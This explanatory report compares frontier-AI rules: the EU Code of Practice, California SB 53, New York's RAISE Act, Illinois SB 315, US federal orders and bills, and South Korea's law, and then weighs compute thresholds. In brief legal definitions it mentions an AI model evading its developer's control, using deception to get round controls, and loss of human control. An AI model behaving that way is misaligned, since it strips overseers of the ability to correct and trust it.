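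In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the models in this class to "a handful of companies" and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros. The most recent available count, from May 2026, is more than 30 models. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports this figure second-hand from the research group Epoch AI and rates the evidence as weak. The true number may well be higher, because many developers do not publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. There is no equally recent count of the companies. For comparison, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

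### What the provider must then do

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties beyond those that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming); assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

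These duties barely specify how much testing or protection is enough. The Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. They correspond roughly to the four duties as follows.

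| Duty in Article 55 | Main commitments in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Analyse each risk using model evaluations and other evidence (Commitment 3) |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Adopt a safety and security framework (1), identify risks (2), decide whether they are acceptable (4), apply safeguards (5), report on the model to the AI Office (7) and allocate responsibility within the company (8) |
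| Report serious incidents | Track incidents and report them by set deadlines (9) |
| Ensure cybersecurity | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it (6) |

The remaining commitment covers record-keeping and the publication of summaries.

The framework is the provider's general plan for managing risk, and the model report shows how the provider applied the plan to a particular model. Before release, the provider compares the model's risks with acceptance criteria. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The provider writes these criteria itself, so two signatories could reach different decisions about equally risky models. The AI Office receives both documents and can challenge criteria it finds too lax.

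Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the drafters disagreed over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to matters such as fundamental rights. The resulting list favours extreme dangers and barely covers fundamental rights, although Article 3(65) names them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion over which ones they identify.

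*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that incident reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the provider's response. Under the text of the chapter (available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a signatory has two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

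### Who signed the Code, and what signing achieves

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters of the code, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

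Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, PPC Land reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

The list has become shorter since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on the first signatories. It does not reliably show which companies have models with systemic risk, because providers without such models may also sign the safety chapter, and several small companies on the list probably did.

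Signing the Code of Practice does not oblige the Commission to assume that a provider complies with the Act. Article 55 only lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, and under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* says signatories receive a "presumption of conformity", which would create that obligation. But Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards (official technical standards published for use with EU law), and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

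A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Schwab and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, so the detailed commitments bind only signatories.

### Responsibility inside the provider

Commitment 8 concerns who within a company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines this commitment and concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The measure requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities, and the Code suggests who might hold each one.

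| Responsibility | What it involves | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Examining independently whether the whole process works, and reporting to the board | The head of internal audit |

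Suppose tests suggest that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The head of product, as risk owner, must have safeguards built before release. The risk officer checks whether the tests and safeguards follow the company's framework. Internal audit examines whether such checks generally work, and the board committee supervises all three. Under the Code, the risk officer may not also run research or product development, because someone with a launch date to meet has a reason to play down the test results.

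The provider must describe this allocation in its framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which is much harder to verify than an organisation chart. In such a culture, the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

The study interprets all three measures by their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Its recommendations are not binding, but the AI Office and signatories can use them as a common starting point for deciding whether an arrangement is adequate.

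The legal duty stays with the provider even when its staff divide the work in this way. If the head of product releases the model against the risk officer's advice and the provider breaches Article 55 as a result, the Commission can fine the provider, but the Act gives it no power to fine either manager for that breach.

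## How do the United States and South Korea define a frontier model?

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. South Korea uses the same figure but adds further conditions. No US federal statute defines the term. The federal government instead uses a classified test to select models by their ability to attack computer systems. Congress is considering several bills that would regulate frontier models.

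### Where the figure came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. No model released by then was thought to have used that many. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

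California's legislature adopted the figure of 10^26 in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which covered models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that the threshold would go out of date because nobody could add other metrics to it. They said it might come to cover routine models and miss smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The state bills that followed put more weight on transparency and less on liability, but kept the same figure.

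### California's definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It relies on disclosure and does not restrict models' capabilities, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents as the law's central feature. The law contains four definitions, each built on the one before, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces.

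California's law defines a **foundation model** as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so a weather model or a chess program is outside the law however much compute its developer used. Unlike the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, California's doesn't require the model to perform its tasks competently. This makes little practical difference, since a company is unlikely to use 10^26 operations to train a model that performs badly.

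A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Without the word "integer", a developer might have argued that training steps done in whole-number arithmetic did not count. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Later training can therefore turn a model into a frontier model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and later uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model although the original was not.

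Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the statute does not list what compute to include and exclude. "Computing for" reinforcement learning presumably covers the attempts that the model generates as well as the updates to its parameters. It is less clear whether a developer has to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or how large an error in the estimate is acceptable. These questions matter only to companies close to the threshold, because the answers determine whether the law applies to them.

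A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. A laboratory is therefore covered from the start of a run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations. Because the definition refers to compute that the developer itself uses, a business that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute seems not to be a frontier developer, even though the resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in all.

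A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. All their revenue counts, even if it has nothing to do with AI, so a small frontier developer owned by a large supermarket chain would qualify. Investment does not count as revenue, which excludes an independent start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing.

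### What each tier owes

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model at release, including its intended uses and any restrictions | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
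| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models | Every frontier developer |
| Not punish staff who report serious dangers | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and of any part outside evaluators played in them, to the report on each model | Large frontier developers |
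| Send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house | Large frontier developers |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company | Large frontier developers |

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

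Most of the duties in California's law concern "catastrophic risk", but none of its four definitions depends on whether a model is dangerous. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information from the model does not count if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

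The threshold for reporting some incidents is surprisingly high. The theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can qualify without injury, but only if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

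These duties are light compared with a licensing system, partly by design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. On this view a blunt threshold is tolerable, because a company that is covered unnecessarily loses little more than the time spent writing documents, although a company that is wrongly left out produces no evidence.

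### The yearly review

The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to change the definitions.

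The statute also gives each definition an aim. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. Because the first aim defines the frontier by how advanced a model is relative to others, rather than by how dangerous it is, it would support raising the threshold if leading developers began training models with 10^27 operations.

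In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it in advance, but outsiders often have to estimate how much compute was used. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish accounts, but a developer starting a long training run in autumn may not yet know its revenue for the year.

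The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition in a law or regulation, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally defined a frontier model differently. Under an early print of the bill from the New York State Senate, a model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if it was produced by distilling such a model. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 kept both criteria, but a distilled model had to have cost more than $5 million in compute. Its main duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

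In 2025 the tests for operations and cost were roughly equivalent. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed takes about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $1 per chip-hour, the same training would cost $56 million, and the model would no longer have met the cost test. As computing became cheaper, a law that required both tests would have covered fewer and fewer models unless someone lowered the dollar figure.

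The distillation clause would have covered distilled models that stayed below 10^26 operations. But the developer of a distilled model might not know how much compute was used to train the larger one, particularly if the developer had only bought access to the larger model's outputs.

Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 replaced this design with one close to California's and changed the company test to revenue of $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws in California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by a single training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A distilled model trained with less compute is outside all three laws under that definition.

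Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, considered the convergence more important than the remaining differences, which they called minor but meaningful. One difference is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and usually 15 days in California. New York also assigns oversight of large developers to a new office in its financial regulator. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

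Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the law again defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reassures clients that it is not aimed at the tools most businesses build or customise. The law's main innovation is an annual audit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that independent auditors must check whether leading developers comply with the safety frameworks they wrote for themselves. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during the negotiations over the RAISE Act, in which the industry had a great deal of influence.

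The Illinois law applies from 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties on frameworks and audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The line between large and smaller developers matters more in Illinois than in California, because only large developers in Illinois have to pay for an outside audit each year.

Bailey (2026) compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise points to signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state regulation. The shared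 definition is useful because a developer can use one compute estimate in all three states.

### The federal government's "covered" models

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by how good it is at cyber operations and does not mention compute. It tells several agencies to create a classified process for measuring this ability and to decide how good a model must be to qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

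This definition is based on one kind of danger, hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It could cover a small model with exceptional hacking skills, whatever its training compute and even if it lacked a wide range of other abilities. Developers cannot work out before training whether a model will qualify, because the capability does not exist yet and the test is secret. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

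Being covered does not trigger duties under the order. The agencies were to design a voluntary framework by 1 August 2026, the date that Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* derives from the order's 60-day deadline. Under it, a developer could do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
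- help the government choose which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure

The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It therefore treats covered models both as possible threats and as tools that defenders should have before attackers do.

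The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or pre-approval of new models. The government seems to have moved some way from this in practice. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and a further order and an accord followed in September. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that would require approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration was already doing.

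Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The June order does little to settle which companies must meet that deadline, since it defines a type of model but no category of developer. The government appears to have published neither the cyber threshold nor a list of covered models, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar models alike. The secrecy also limits what California can learn from the federal approach, although its technology department must consider federal guidance.

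### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal definitions are in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's definition of a foundation model almost word for word, adding only that the model must be made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. This requirement brings it within Congress's powers.

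The compute figure is meant to be the same too. The U.S. House of Representatives' copy of the bill prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. This is plainly a typo, since the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives 10^26.

The bill departs from California in how it sorts companies. It has three tiers, and each higher one carries the duties of those below.

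| Tier | Company test, counting affiliates, over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have its compliance audited every year; register with the regulator |
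| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

Spending on AI development is a better measure than revenue of what the tiers are supposed to capture. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $200 million would be large under the bill but not in California. A software company with revenue of $600 million a year that had trained one frontier model and spent $400 million on AI would be large in California but in the lowest tier under the bill. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would fall outside the higher tiers, because the bill requires both spending and revenue.

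The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. It requires the official to set them so that they cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances let developers do more with less compute, so models below 10^26 operations could become dangerous. The official would then have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

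The bill also treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, which closes the gap in California's definition. But the bill's original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target of that ban. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws that regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

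### The newer bills

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Representative Sara Jacobs's office published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff announced another bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

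Hashim and colleagues find that all three proposals share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's definitions would still matter even if one passed.

The bills differ most in what they require once a model is covered. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before developers could release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet government safety standards before internal use or release, and hold developers liable for some harms. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

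The stronger these powers are, the more harm a badly drawn definition does. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish some documents. Under the MONITOR Act, the same developer would have to wait for permission to release the model, and a small company might run out of money first. A dangerous model that the definition missed would need no federal approval. A definition that works well enough for a transparency law may therefore be too crude for a licensing law.

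As of early December 2026, none of the three is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT said that no system in Korea or abroad met all of these conditions.

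The extra conditions bring South Korea's definition closer to one based on danger. They make it less likely that the law will cover an outdated or harmless model merely because its training used a lot of compute. They also remove much of the certainty that a compute threshold provides, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 FLOP still has to know how the ministry judges the model's technology and risks.

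An operator with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The Act has no revenue test for these duties. They apply to "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop AI and companies that offer products built on it. As worded, the Act could therefore also make a system builder responsible, whereas the American state laws focus on whoever trained the model.

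The penalties are small. The ministry can order an operator to correct a violation, and can fine an operator that ignores the order up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### One model under five laws

Consider a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a realistic amount. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters that learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

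6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The last column of the table shows which of the enacted laws would cover such a model.

| Law | Which models it covers | Effect of company size | Applies from | Covers the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Those presumed to qualify above 10^25 FLOP, and any the Commission designates | None on coverage | August 2025 | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
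| California, SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems of at least 10^26 FLOP that meet the further conditions | None on coverage | January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Foundation models above 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Foundation models above 10^26 | More duties for large developers | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | No |

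Suppose first that the developer is a company with annual revenue of $300 million. In the EU, it must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. In South Korea and the three American states, the model is below the threshold, so the frontier rules do not apply.

If a company with revenue of $100 billion owned the same model, nothing in the last column would change. Revenue matters under the American laws only after a company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. In the EU both companies would have the same duties, but the maximum fine would be €15 million for the smaller one and $3 billion, or 3% of turnover, for the larger one.

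Revenue would start to matter if the developer trained the model further with another 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10^26. In California, the company with $300 million in revenue would then be a frontier developer and would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. The company with $100 billion would be a large frontier developer and would also have to publish a safety framework. If the larger company had acquired the smaller one, the smaller one would also be a large frontier developer, even if it operated independently, because California adds the revenue of affiliates together.

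New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would have treated the model as a frontier model even at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer had distilled it from a larger model that met the act's compute and cost tests. At half of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, training the smaller model would have cost about $43 million, well above the $5 million minimum for distilled models.

The federal order of June 2026 could apply to the model at either level of compute and under either owner. The model would be a covered frontier model if the NSA's director found it good enough at cyber operations. The developer could then choose whether to give the government early access.

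## Is training compute a good way to find the most dangerous models?

Training compute is a reasonable first test for finding models that may be dangerous, but a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. It works best for models at the frontier, where new abilities usually appear first, and less well for the models that follow them, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. By 2026 some capable models were trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and some outdated ones with much more.

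### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the fullest defence of using training compute to identify the most dangerous models. Its main argument is that risk tends to rise with training compute. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training objective, a regularity known as a scaling law, and models with smaller errors tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more things and rely on them more heavily.

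Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do and how much harm it causes. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly even while the model's error falls smoothly. The harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

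They also list five practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and so can protect the weights from theft during training. A company that rents out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Evading a threshold is hard because using less compute with the same method produces a worse model. And compute costs money, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price that they considered optimistic. This advantage shrinks over time because the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

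They recommend compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. The developer could drop its early precautions if the model turned out to be harmless. But a dangerous model below the threshold would miss this examination. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way under the Digital Services Act, which requires a platform to assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has shown that it does harm.

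### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and President Biden's order were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

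Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But these comparisons measure size in parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in compute. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on enough data. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes as much compute as one with 180 billion parameters and about 670 billion tokens.

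Hooker also objected that policymakers had not justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. These criticisms still hold. Another complaint was that the laws did not specify how to count operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines resolve most of this problem for the EU, but California's law still leaves several questions open.

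Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that use them, which mostly require reporting and testing. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute does not measure risk, but it does not address the several ways a dangerous model can stay below the threshold.

### Better algorithms and data

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast this happens by combining many benchmarks into one scale of capability and comparing models' scores with their training compute and release dates. In its central estimate, capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. A year of progress is therefore worth this much extra compute:

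e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At this rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^23 by the end of 2026. That is just above the level at which the European Commission expects a model to be general-purpose.

Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate that the required compute halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that it falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 50-fold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

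| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed at the end of 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models only | 9-fold | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 3.2 × 10^22 |
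| MIRI | 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe over such a long period. A thousand H100 chips at half their peak speed would finish that training run in about 12 minutes. The often-quoted rate of threefold a year partly measures the falling cost of using models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives it from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

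Ho considers all such estimates shaky. Many developers keep their training compute secret, some tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and the statistical methods make doubtful assumptions, such as that every laboratory has equally good software at a given time. A critic has argued that one of Ho's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too high. Still, almost all the evidence suggests that the compute needed to match a given model falls several-fold each year. Even at the slowest rate in the table, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take less than 10^24 FLOP two and a half years later.

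One reply is that the gains from modern methods depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. As Epoch AI reads the results, the transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, and would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 if the trend continued. Someone with a single computer therefore gains much less from modern methods than a large laboratory does. This somewhat eases the worry about hobbyists, but it does little to defend the legal thresholds, because the developers likely to stay below them train with 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, where these results imply large gains. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is a long extrapolation.

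A better reply is that the leading laboratories use the improved methods too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, a new dangerous ability should usually appear first in a model well above the threshold, where regulators would see it. But they would have little time before models trained with much less compute could have it too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after about 15 months, and 10^24 after another 15.

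*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models. Rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model. Lowering the threshold also applies the rules to more small developers and harmless models, so Heim and Koessler think it could reasonably move in either direction.

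### Distillation

Distilled models also need less training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for current models, which is far from certain, a developer could distil a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into one trained with 3 × 10^24. The smaller model would be well below the EU threshold, because the EU doesn't count the compute used to train the larger one.

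One defence of the threshold is that a distilled model mostly learns what a larger model could already do. If the larger model was above the threshold, its developer has had to examine those abilities and can warn others about them. However, the distilled model does not necessarily have the same safeguards, and its developer may be a different company in another country.

How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up, by distillation or otherwise. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were at most about a year behind the frontier. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capabilities that the leading closed models had shown 6–7 months earlier. A regulator that learns of a dangerous ability from a frontier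 model may have only months before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

### Reasoning, and compute at the time of use

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this training lets a developer use about a tenth as much compute for pre-training without losing performance. In its example, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one given $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older methods.

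This helps explain why GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Every earlier generation of GPT had used more than the one before. Epoch AI attributes the exception partly to competition, which left OpenAI without time to work out how to apply the new methods to a very large model, where they were harder to use. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but there seems to be no public figure for its training compute to check the forecast against.

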